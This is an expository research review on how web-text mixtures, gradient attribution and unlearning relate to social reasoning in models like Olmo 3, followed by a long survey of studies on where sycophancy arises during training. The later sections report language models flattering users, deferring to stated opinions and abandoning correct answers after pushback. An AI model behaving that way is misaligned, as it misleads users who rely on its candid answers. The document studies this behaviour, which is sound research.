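Larger experiments on web text also use SocialIQA as a test. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues sorted web pages into the 24 topics and 24 formats that Matlin and colleagues later used. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, changing the mix of topics or formats to improve scores on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), HellaSwag or both. They also tested two quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The table shows the share of four kinds of social text in each mix. A dash means the reweighting did not set that share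 directly.

| Training mix | Social life | Literature | Comment sections | Creative writing | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 4.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 49.9% |
| Topics chosen for MMLU | 0.1% | 1.5% | – | – | 48.8% |
| Topics chosen for HellaSwag | 6.1% | 1.7% | – | – | 47.6% |
| Topics chosen for both | 5.1% | 1.3% | – | – | 47.8% |
| Formats chosen for MMLU | – | – | 8.7% | 0.4% | 50.6% |
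| Formats chosen for HellaSwag | – | – | 4.8% | 1.0% | 48.7% |
| Formats chosen for both | – | – | 6.2% | 0.3% | 47.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 47.9% |
| DCLM filter | 4.4% | 7.7% | 12.4% | 5.4% | 50.7% |

Removing nearly all pages about social life lowered the SocialIQA score by only about one point, and the mix with the most such pages scored lower still. Across the six mixes with a known share of these pages, the correlation between that share and the SocialIQA score is only 0.03. For the share of comment sections, it is 0.82, with a p-value of about 0.04. Perhaps people arguing and answering each other teach a model more about motives than articles about relationships do. But with 24 formats, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Wettig and colleagues also did not tune any mix for SocialIQA or vary comment sections on their own.

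The differences are also small compared with ordinary variation between training runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora and repeated the 1-billion-parameter runs with three random seeds. On most tasks, the standard deviation between repeats was as high as two points for some corpora. With a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the largest gap in the SocialIQA column is 3.3. Small experiments also predicted poorly which corpus would do best on SocialIQA at the larger size, which is another reason to doubt a ranking based on one set of runs.

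DataDecide includes models trained on Dolma 1.7, an earlier relative of Olmo 3's training data, and models trained on the same corpus without Reddit, which is a comparison needed to test the hypothesis. Magnusson and colleagues built the collection to study how well small experiments predict larger ones. Because they released the models, researchers could give both sets a false-belief test, or the Perez questions about users' opinions, without training anything new. Models this small might score near chance on both. Testing persuasion would take more work, because researchers would first have to turn these base models into assistants that people could talk to.

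## Tracing social reasoning back to the training corpus

Training-data attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each training document pushed a finished model toward given answers, without training a new model for every data mixture. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used it to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The method requires the training documents, which most developers keep private.

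### From a document to a score

A gradient is a list with one number for every weight in a model. Each number is the rate at which the model's loss on some text would rise if that weight increased slightly. In training, the model moves its weights a small step against the gradient, which lowers its loss on that text. The same step also changes its loss on every other text. If g(x) is the gradient for a training document *x*, and g(q) is the gradient for a test question *q* with its correct answer, a step of size η on the document has roughly this effect on the question:

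change in loss on q ≈ −η × g(x) · g(q)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the question's gradient is (0.8, 0.6). A document with gradient (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so a step of size 0.1 on that document lowers the loss on the question by about 0.096. A document with gradient (0.6, −0.8) gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so learning from it makes no difference to the loss on the question.

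Olmo 3 has billions of weights, so Matlin and colleagues compressed each gradient by random projection to 256 numbers per weight matrix. They rescaled the gradients using typical patterns in 100,000 random training documents and in the test questions, so that directions common to nearly all text would count for less. They gave every gradient the same length, because otherwise a document with unusually large gradients would score highly whatever its content. Finally, they compared each document's gradient with the average gradient of a test's questions.

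The document gradients came from the base model and the question gradients from the chat version, which follows the format of the tests more reliably. Both models had finished training, and a document used early in training may have affected Olmo 3 quite differently at the time. The scores therefore only approximate a document's influence during training.

### 576 kinds of text

Scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret, so the team averaged them within each of the 576 bins formed by the 24 topics and 24 formats introduced earlier. After deduplication, the corpus had about 1.26 billion documents, and classifiers assigned a topic and a format to 1.10 billion of them. The bins differ enormously in size. Academic writing about science and technology makes up 14% of the tokens, while only 436 documents combine the topic Social Life with the format Documentation.

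The team took up to 10,000 documents from each bin because a random sample would have left many bins nearly empty. This gave a total of 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens. The design measures how much a typical document of each kind contributes to the model, but not each kind's total contribution, which also depends on how much of it there was.

Matlin and colleagues chose four tests to compare social questions with scientific ones, and reasoning with knowledge. SocialIQA covers social reasoning, and the social-science part of MMLU covers social knowledge. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, covers scientific reasoning, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU covers scientific knowledge. For each test, the team rescaled the 576 bin averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of +2 means a bin's documents are two standard deviations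 more helpful than those in an average bin. A negative score means the documents are less helpful than average, though not necessarily harmful.

| Test | Format with the highest average score | Conversational or personal bins in the top 20 | Correlation with SocialIQA's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Customer Support (+1.07) | 10 | – |
| MMLU social sciences | Documentation (+2.40) | 0 | 0.06 |
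| ARC-Challenge | Documentation (+1.97) | 0 | 0.22 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | Documentation (+2.29) | 0 | 0.09 |

Of the four tests, SocialIQA has the most unusual profile. Customer support, FAQ pages and question-and-answer forums all help with it, as do the topics Literature and Social Life, which are less helpful than average for the other three tests. News articles are less helpful than average for all four.

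The details support the hypothesis less clearly than this suggests. Documentation, which includes manuals, technical guides and source code, is the second-best format for SocialIQA (+0.44), ahead of FAQ pages (+0.35). The 20 best bins for SocialIQA are split evenly between conversational or personal text and formal or structured text. Industrial documentation ranks second out of all 576 bins, although it has only 0.6 words about mental states per thousand, compared with 5.1 in the corpus as a whole. Social Life forums, with 15.6, rank ninth. Formal documents may help with skills that all multiple-choice tests require, such as careful reading, while conversational ones help with the social content. The scores can't separate these contributions.

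Fiction does worse than the hypothesis predicts. Creative Writing, the format that includes short stories and novel chapters, is close to neutral for SocialIQA. The Literature topic covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and the humanities, so a high score for Literature doesn't necessarily mean that novels help. Most novels probably fall in the bin that combines the Literature topic with the Creative Writing format. That bin is the third largest in the corpus, at 46.6 billion tokens, but it isn't among the top 20 for SocialIQA.

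### One very small bin

Literature in the Customer Support format has the highest SocialIQA score of any bin, +16.0, but it scores −7.3 on MMLU's social sciences, −1.9 on ARC-Challenge and −5.8 on MMLU's science and mathematics. Matlin and colleagues describe its contents as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs, averaging 245 words a document. SocialIQA questions are also short and concern people in a described situation, so the bin may help partly because its documents resemble the test.

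The bin has only about 34,000 documents, or 0.003% of those the classifiers sorted. The format classifier was about 92% accurate on its validation set, so misfiled pages could easily fill a bin this small. The format is defined as "troubleshooting guides for a general audience", which wouldn't include book-club discussions. Another tiny bin, customer support for History and Geography, scores −9.3 on average across six other tests of social, moral and language understanding. These extreme scores in both directions suggest that the bins contain unusual pages. If many of the pages share a template, for example, averaging results over 10,000 of them would mostly measure the template's effect.

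One extreme bin can also distort the averages. Customer Support averages +1.07 over 24 topics, but its Literature bin contributes 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.67 of that. The other 23 topics average about +0.42, almost the same as Documentation. Literature helps SocialIQA by 0.91 more than it helps ARC-Challenge, and the same bin accounts for about 0.75 of that difference. The result for Social Life is more reliable. It scores 0.59 higher for SocialIQA than for the other tests on average, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.85, compared with 0.01 to 2.94 for Literature.

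The paper concludes that social and scientific reasoning draw on more distinct text than social and scientific knowledge do, because the largest topic difference is 0.91 for the two reasoning tests and 0.63 for the two knowledge tests. But the 0.91 is for Literature alone, and the next largest difference for the reasoning tests, 0.67 for Travel, is barely above 0.63.

### How different is SocialIQA?

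The paper's appendix text and project page give correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 among the other three profiles, but the captions of two figures give 0.53 to 0.86. Only the wider range fits the appendix's other results. The appendix reports that the average correlation among the three profiles is 0.52 higher than their average correlation with SocialIQA. Their average correlation with SocialIQA is (0.06 + 0.22 + 0.09) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.12, so the average among the three must be about 0.64, which is too low if all three correlations are between 0.76 and 0.86. The three profiles are therefore less alike than the appendix text suggests.

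Matlin and colleagues also state that one bin does not drive SocialIQA's low correlations, but their own numbers show that one bin has a large effect. For scores rescaled in this way, the correlation between tests *a* and *b* is an average over the bins:

r = (1/576) × Σ zₐ z_b

The variance of each profile is the average of its squared scores, which is 1. The Literature bin contributes 16² ÷ 576 ≈ 0.44 of SocialIQA's variance, nearly half, and about 0.09 of the variance for MMLU's social sciences. It also lowers the correlation between those two tests by 16 × 7.31 ÷ 576 ≈ 0.20. Removing it gives:

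r ≈ (0.06 + 0.20) / √((1 − 0.44) × (1 − 0.09)) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives about 0.37 for ARC-Challenge and 0.35 for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. SocialIQA still differs from the other tests, but by about 0.28 instead of 0.52.

The difference is also hard to interpret. The other three tests consist of school or academic questions, while SocialIQA is about everyday situations, so its profile could differ because it tests social reasoning or because it isn't an exam. The team ran several other tests of social reasoning. The most relevant is ToMBench, a broad theory-of-mind test on which the model scored 64%, against 33% for guessing. Of ToMBench's 20 best bins, 19 are formal or structured text, such as documentation, legal notices and academic writing. The exception is the same Literature bin. In this respect ToMBench looks more like the MMLU tests than like SocialIQA, so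 it is safer to attribute the unusual profile to SocialIQA than to social reasoning in general.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) that dialogue-rich text also influenced both reasoning tests more than the knowledge tests. The evidence for this on ARC-Challenge is weak. The Literature bin scores higher on the ARC questions the model got right (−0.8) than on those it got wrong (−6.8), but both scores are negative. None of ARC's 20 best bins is conversational, and comment sections are its worst format.

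### Which text contributes most in total

A kind of text can be very helpful per document and still contribute little to the finished model if the corpus contains little of it. The Literature bin contains about 0.01 billion tokens, while technical documentation about science and technology, which ranks eighth for SocialIQA, contains 19.9 billion. Even if its score were only +1, the technical documentation would contribute over a hundred times as much as Literature when weighted by tokens. Matlin and colleagues applied this weighting and found that technical and tutorial bins made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA.

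Whether technical or conversational text is the main source of social reasoning therefore depends on whether we use the total or the average per document. The total is more useful for explaining where the existing ability came from. The average is more useful for deciding what to add, so it is the better guide for the hypothesis, which is about raising the share of social text. But a developer can't add much more of the most helpful bin, because only 34,000 such documents exist. Ai2 also cautions that the results don't provide a simple recipe, such as adding more literature.

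### Testing the map by unlearning

Attribution predicts which documents matter, and unlearning offers a way to test the predictions. Unlearning is further training meant to undo what a model learned from chosen documents. The team chose some documents for the base model to forget and about 23,000 from other topics for it to retain. At each step, they calculated:

update = g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖

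Moving the weights against this update lowers the loss on the retained documents and raises it on the chosen ones. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps one from overwhelming the other. Unlearning changes only a small set of added weights, which are merged into the model at the end. It stops when the model predicts the chosen documents no better than the original model predicted shuffled versions of them. It also stops after 5,000 steps or if a general-knowledge score falls below 90% of its original value.

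For each of the 24 topics, Matlin and colleagues compared unlearning the 200 documents with the most influence on a test against unlearning random documents from the same topic. They ran each comparison with three random seeds, giving 72 pairs per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after forgetting the influential documents than after forgetting the random ones.

| Test | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval | p-value |
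|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 | 0.00001 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.23 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | over 0.99 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect. The three seeds for a topic aren't independent, but the result remains significant when each topic counts as one observation (p = 0.022). The paper's first version describes equal numbers of targeted documents and random control documents, but *Capabilibara* (HCAI-Lab, 2026), the team's data page, lists 200 targeted and 1,000 random ones. The larger control would make the SocialIQA result somewhat more impressive, but unlearning runs until it meets a stopping rule, so more documents don't necessarily mean more damage.

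This test is not fully independent of the attribution, because the team selected documents whose gradients point the same way as SocialIQA's, then moved the model in the opposite direction on those documents. By the formula at the start of this section, this should raise the loss on SocialIQA regardless of where the model learned its social reasoning. The result therefore confirms that the approximation works for SocialIQA, though its failure on the other tests is a reason for caution about using it elsewhere. The result doesn't show that a model trained without those documents would be worse at social reasoning, because such a model could have learned the same things from other text.

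SocialIQA performance also seems unusually easy to damage. In other runs, the team unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on average on ARC-Challenge, but by 1.8 on SocialIQA. The random controls should account for this general fragility. Still, differences between documents are more likely to show up on a test whose scores change easily, which may partly explain why only SocialIQA produced a clear result.

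Differences between topics were harder to detect. When the team unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, the Education and Jobs topic caused the most damage on average, lowering the SocialIQA score by 2.7 points. But unlearning random documents from the whole corpus lowered that score about as much as unlearning a fairly damaging topic. Much of the loss may therefore come from the unlearning procedure itself.

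### Hints, faux pas and false beliefs

The most interesting result for user modeling comes from a separate unlearning experiment on three pooled ToMBench tasks, which involve understanding hints, recognizing faux pas and explaining why people in a story say things they don't literally mean. Unlearning documents about Social Life lowered accuracy on these tasks by 24.4 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 38.0), after subtracting the loss from a control run. Unlearning science and mathematics documents lowered it by only 0.8 points, and Social Life was a clear outlier among the 24 topics.

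Scores on first-order false-belief tasks, such as the one in which Sean looks for his moved book, did not change measurably. Text about relationships may therefore matter more for understanding what people mean than for tracking what they have seen. That would fit the earlier evidence that false-belief tasks depend heavily on tracking events. It would also matter for flattery, since a model has to recognize that a remark would embarrass someone before it can choose to avoid it. However, the base model's scores were already saturated on several ToMBench tasks. If false belief was one of them, we can conclude very little from the lack of change.

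The size of the loss is also uncertain. The figure of 0.244 comes from one way of scoring the answers, but under the paper's primary measure the loss was 0.123, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.208. Both figures come from nine results (three tasks with three seeds each), eight of which showed a loss (p = 0.039). Even the smaller loss is large for an experiment of this kind, and the contrast with science is what the hypothesis predicts.

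Unlearning Social Life hurt the model's performance on these tasks more than unlearning any other topic, but its attribution score was only middling, so it would not have stood out on the attribution map. Across all topics, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. Matlin and colleagues base their claim about theory of mind on the unlearning result alone, which seems right. The mismatch also makes the attribution profile for ToMBench, which is dominated by formal text, weak evidence that formal text teaches theory of mind.

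Removing a kind of text before training may do less harm than unlearning it afterward. When Wettig and colleagues cut nearly all Social Life pages from the training mixture, SocialIQA scores fell by only about one point. Their models were smaller and the test was different, so this doesn't contradict the unlearning result. A model that never reads those pages can learn from other pages instead, while unlearning may disturb skills that the model acquired from many sources.

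Results from another of the team's tests, SimpleToM, fit the earlier finding that predicting people and adapting to them are different skills. The model correctly answered 68.5% of questions about a character's mental state, but only 49.3% of those about the character's behavior and 45.6% of those that required judging that behavior. Guessing would score 50% on each kind. The team computed attribution scores for all three but based its claims only on the mental-state questions, because attribution can't explain an ability the model lacks.

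### Code, mathematics and other models

The grid covers only web pages and PDFs, leaving out the separate collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia that make up about a tenth of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. The study therefore can't establish whether code and mathematics help or harm social reasoning, which is half of the hypothesis. The nearest evidence is that web pages about software development support ARC-Challenge by 0.56 more than SocialIQA. This is only a relative difference, and such pages include forum threads and tutorials as well as programs. The study also doesn't trace anything to mid-training, SFT or preference training.

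The full analysis covers a single model, but the paper's August 2026 revision adds checks on two others, Comma, which was trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline, which was trained on filtered web pages. Unlearning also had a selective effect in both, but the map of which text supports which ability did not carry over between corpora. A developer with a different corpus would therefore need a new map, since customer support or literary discussion might not help. Making the original map took roughly 30,000 of the study's about 37,000 GPU-hours.

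None of these tests measured flattery or persuasion. The same method could estimate which documents favor a flattering reply and which favor a candid one, by comparing the gradients of the two replies to the same user. Researchers have mostly tried to find the source of such behavior in other ways. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked false-belief scores through OLMo 2's training, which can show when an ability appears but can't link it to particular documents. Yang and colleagues score whole training datasets by how strongly they activate a direction inside the model that is associated with sycophancy.

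## When flattery appears during training

If models learn to flatter from human writing, they should flatter users even before anyone trains them as assistants. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount the early results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave some of the same questions to OpenAI's base models and found that they agreed with users little or not at all. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user. Google's largest PaLM base models did agree with users, and instruction tuning made them agree more.

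If all of these results are right, base models from different developers differ in how much they defer. Their training data could be the reason, but the models also differed in other ways, and so did the prompts.

### The case against human preferences

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, pointed to preference training instead. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, in which people had chosen the more helpful reply, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. People also favored truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6%.

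The team then examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, this model gave a well-written reply that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

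Preference training can reward flattery, but the same paper contains evidence that it isn't the only cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, although two kinds of sycophancy increased during that stage. Using the same preference model to choose the best of several replies made two of the three kinds less common. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contributed too.

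*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) weakens the case further. It examines three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Training directly on users' approval can still make a model flatter them excessively. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that it was obsequious. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company said the cause was too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the other reward models that kept flattery in check.

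### Gap, push and flip

Many of these tests count how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this count mixes two things: how far a user's claim moves the model, and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They separated the two with multiple-choice questions. The model sees each question once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". From the probabilities it gives to the options, they calculate:

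gap₀ = ln p₀(own answer) − ln p₀(suggested answer)

gap₁ = ln p₁(own answer) − ln p₁(suggested answer)

push = gap₀ − gap₁

Here p₀ is the probability without the suggestion and p₁ the probability with it. A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀. Suppose that C is correct, the user suggests B, and two models respond as follows:

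| | C (correct) | B (suggested) | Gap | Push | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question alone | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | – | – |
| Base model, with suggestion | 35% | 45% | −0.25 | 1.35 | Yes |
| Assistant, question alone | 96% | 2% | 3.87 | – | – |
| Assistant, with suggestion | 90.7% | 7.3% | 2.52 | 1.35 | No |

The suggestion multiplied the odds of B against C by about 3.9 in both models, but only the base model changed its answer. A test that counted changed answers would therefore rate the assistant as less sycophantic, although the user influenced it just as much.

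Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages, each a base model and its descendants. Two lineages share the Llama 3.1 base model. Post-training made the models two to twenty times firmer, depending on the lineage and the questions, but mostly changed their accuracy by only a few points. Firmer models are more likely to keep their answers when users challenge them, whether those answers are right or wrong.

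Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The team varied who made the claim and how insistently, then compared ten pairs of suggestions across the four base models, their five released descendants and four datasets. For example, a professor's claim should count for more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The released models agreed with their base models on which suggestion was stronger in 196 of 200 comparisons.

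However, some of this effect comes from the mere mention of an answer rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it moved the models at least half as far as a professor's claim that the answer was B. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Post-training raised this added effect to between two and four units in three lineages but left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama 3.1.

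Capitulation followed a different pattern. Yao and colleagues tested for it by having the user reply to a correct answer with, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test this way mostly kept their answers. The released models generally gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In Tülu 3, an open recipe built on Llama 3.1, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every training stage.

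Naming another answer had a much stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, but on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was the exception and gave up only about a quarter, so post-training doesn't have to produce this behavior.

Base models capitulate too. Llama 3.1's base model gave up about half of its answers when the user named an alternative. Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which small base models abandoned about half of their answers after a bare challenge. This suggests that post-training usually worsens capitulation rather than creating it.

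### Watching yielding develop

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed the behavior much more closely, through 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages. In one of their questions, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured:

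capitulation = P(change | opposing opinion) − P(change | neutral remark)

averaged over the two starting verdicts. The neutral remark matters because early models often change their verdict for no reason. At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time. Its capitulation score was 0.24, so it changed its verdict about 70% of the time after an opposing opinion.

Mid-training then introduced instruction data, and the score rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. Part of the rise must come from the model becoming steadier when nobody objected. A probability can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.59 requires a rate of 0.41 or lower after a neutral remark. But the user's opinion also gained influence, because deference, which compares the effects of the user's two possible opinions and doesn't involve the neutral remark, rose over the same period.

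The timing doesn't fit the hypothesis well. When mid-training replaced much of the web text with mathematics, code and model-written data, the model became more likely to abandon its verdict after the user disagreed. It was about as likely as before to defer to an opinion in the user's first message, when it had not yet given a verdict. One plausible explanation is that the new data taught the model how a conversation with an assistant usually goes, including what happens after the user disagrees.

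Other lineages don't fit a simple explanation based on instruction data, though. K2-Horizon 3.7B deferred and capitulated from its first available checkpoint, with no clear trend over 53 checkpoints. Apertus 8B had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but its score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Each new stage also changes more than one thing, and Huang and Cai don't claim to have isolated a cause. The jump in OLMo 3 appears only with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the model's proper chat format.

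Across 29 lineages, the released version typically differed from its base model by 0.11, in either direction. OLMo 3's Instruct version capitulated less than the base model, while its Think version, which reasons before answering, capitulated more.

Post-training had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave way on. Two models with the same average can give way on different questions, so Huang and Cai tested whether an earlier checkpoint could predict which ones a released model would give way on. After accounting for the checkpoint's behavior without pressure, they calculated how much of the remaining prediction error its responses to pressure removed. For six released models with SFT and DPO stages, base models removed at most 15% of that error on the moral questions. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85%, compared with 19% for a model another team trained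 from the same base.

Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant were both trained from the Llama 3.1 base, but they responded very differently to the peanut question. With the opposing opinion, the probability that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while for Meta's assistant it rose only from 49% to 60%. So even if a pretraining mixture affected how much a model yields, tests of the base model would reveal little about which questions the finished assistant will yield on.

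### Three open recipes

Yang and colleagues gave three sycophancy tests to every major checkpoint of three open models. For preference training, SmolLM3 used APO and the other two used DPO. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies. The ELEPHANT figures are raw rates, without the usual subtraction of human rates.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
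|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (right to wrong) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez opinion questions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
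| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure overstates SFT's contribution. A neutral model scores about 50% on the Perez questions, so only the excess over 50 reflects deference. Tülu 3's excess was 34.8 points after SFT and 42.0 after DPO, so SFT accounted for 83% of it. For OLMo 3, the excess after SFT was only 68% of the final model's. The paper's ratio doesn't subtract the 50 points, so it puts even OLMo 3's base model at 88% of the preference-trained score.

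The results on advice are the best evidence that SFT increases flattery. Human replies to the open-ended questions validated the asker's feelings 19% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% for the three base models and 65% to 84% for their SFT versions. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, and excluding those raises the base models' rates to between 37% and 47%, still well below the SFT rates. Models trained mostly to continue web text therefore give somewhat more validating advice than people do, and SFT makes their advice far more validating.

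SFT affected capitulation differently. It lowered all three models' SycEval scores relative to their base versions, but only because the models capitulated less on mathematical questions. Tülu 3's capitulation rate fell from 55% to 28% on mathematical questions and rose from 61% to 80% on medical ones. SmolLM3 changed in much the same way, while OLMo 3's medical rate barely changed. These SFT sets contain a lot of mathematics, which may have made the models firmer in that subject. If so, mathematical data can reduce capitulation on mathematics without making a model more candid about other subjects.

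OLMo 3's deference to opinions rose most in its last training stage, by 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, where flattery shouldn't earn a reward. But OLMo 3's final round also included open-ended chat, so the checkable tasks may not be responsible. The equivalent stage raised Tülu 3's score by only 1.5 points.

### Scoring datasets along a sycophancy direction

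To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a sycophancy direction in each model's activations. They took 450 Perez questions and ran each one twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and once by the other letter. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction v, which they rescaled to length 1. They then scored a training example *x* by how far its average activation a(x) lies along that direction:

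score(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

μ is the average of a(x) over a sample of the model's training data, so an example with average activations scores zero. In a model with only two activations, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), μ is (1.0, 1.0) and a(x) is (1.2, 1.1). The score is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20.

For OLMo 3, pretraining text averaged −0.077, mid-training data −0.021, SFT data +0.052 and preference data +0.066. SFT data scored the same as preference data in SmolLM3 and higher in Tülu 3. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. SFT also used far more examples than preference training, about 17 times as many for OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues infer that most of a model's exposure to sycophancy comes from SFT.

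The individual datasets give reason to doubt this. In both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems about invented people. In one typical problem, a skeptical farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, and the reply calculates their average weight without flattering anyone. High-scoring data generally contains named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while drier, more factual text scores low. The direction may therefore pick up a warm, personal style as much as sycophancy.

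Pushing the models along the direction also produced mixed results. It roughly doubled the sycophancy of replies from SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 on 20 new prompts but had almost no effect on OLMo 3, although pushing the other way made OLMo 3 more candid. Strong pushes also made the models answer "Agree" even when the user disagreed with the claim. The scores are best used to choose which datasets to test, and Yang and colleagues say that they don't establish causes.

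In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for similar directions much earlier in training. They had OLMo 3 checkpoints continue stories about a character with a given trait, such as sycophancy or malice, and about a character with the opposite trait. The difference in average activations between the two sets of stories gave a direction for each trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, though the paper doesn't give a separate starting point for sycophancy. Adding directions from early checkpoints to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behavior.

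This suggests that learning what flattery looks like takes very little text. Even if a corpus with a tenth as much social writing needed ten times as many tokens, the sycophancy direction would form in the first 2% or so of training. So a large model would probably still be able to flatter if the 
share of social writing were cut. DPO weakened the direction's effect in OLMo 3, but in another experiment the same stage made the model give in more. This fits the earlier distinction between ability and default behavior.

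### The same stage with different data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for separating the effect of a training stage from that of its data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then objected to its correct answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

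The preference data contained almost nothing that would explain this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and in 11 of those the user rightly corrected a fact. Preferred replies were no more likely to agree with the user than rejected ones were. When only one of the two replies accepted a false premise, that reply was preferred just 11% of the time.

The cause seems to be the choice of models that wrote the replies. In about half the pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. DPO moves a model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones. The larger Qwen model writes better answers, but it is also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to capitulate, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up both traits.

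Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 versions on replies from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a capitulation rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, reduced it to 0.6%.

The Tülu 3 results confirm that the training stage doesn't determine whether capitulation rises or falls. Capitulation fell slightly with the official DPO data, which came from a larger pool of models. It more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the replies in that data with replies from the same pair of Qwen models.

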